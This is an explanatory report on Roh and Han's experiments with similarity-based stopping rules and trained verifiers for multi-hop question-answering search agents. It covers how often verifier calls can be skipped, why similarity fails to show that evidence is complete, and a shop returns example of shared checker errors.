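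This rule skipped 62 percent of the verifier calls on HotpotQA and 68 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while exact match stayed within 0.3 points of the score with a verifier call after every search. On MuSiQue it skipped 93 percent, but the verifier rarely signaled a stop on that dataset. Similarity is therefore enough to detect when something is plainly missing.

The signal is much worse at showing that the evidence is complete. Given one covered and one uncovered claim, it ranked them correctly only 68 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using gold sentences instead of the system's own claims raised this to 83 to 90 percent, but a deployed system has no gold sentences. When Roh and Han required a rule based only on similarity to be as safe as the verifier, the rule never stopped searching.

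The signal also failed as a second check on the verifier. Roh and Han report that the trained verifier's false approvals came from the same deceptive similarity that caused the signal's errors. With a less stable, untrained verifier, the signal blocked some premature stops, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents and verifiers were small models, so a stronger verifier might make fewer of these mistakes.

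The agent in these tests searched by keywords, so the experiment shows errors shared by two checkers, not by a checker and the search engine. The same problem is likely when a dense search and a checker both rely on similarity, because a passage that ranks high for the wrong reason will also look like good support. For example, the shop's general returns page closely matches a question about returning headphones, so it would rank high and could pass a similarity check even though the clearance terms are missing. A rule that requires the clearance terms whenever the order record shows a clearance item would catch the error, because it does not depend on how closely the page matches the question.
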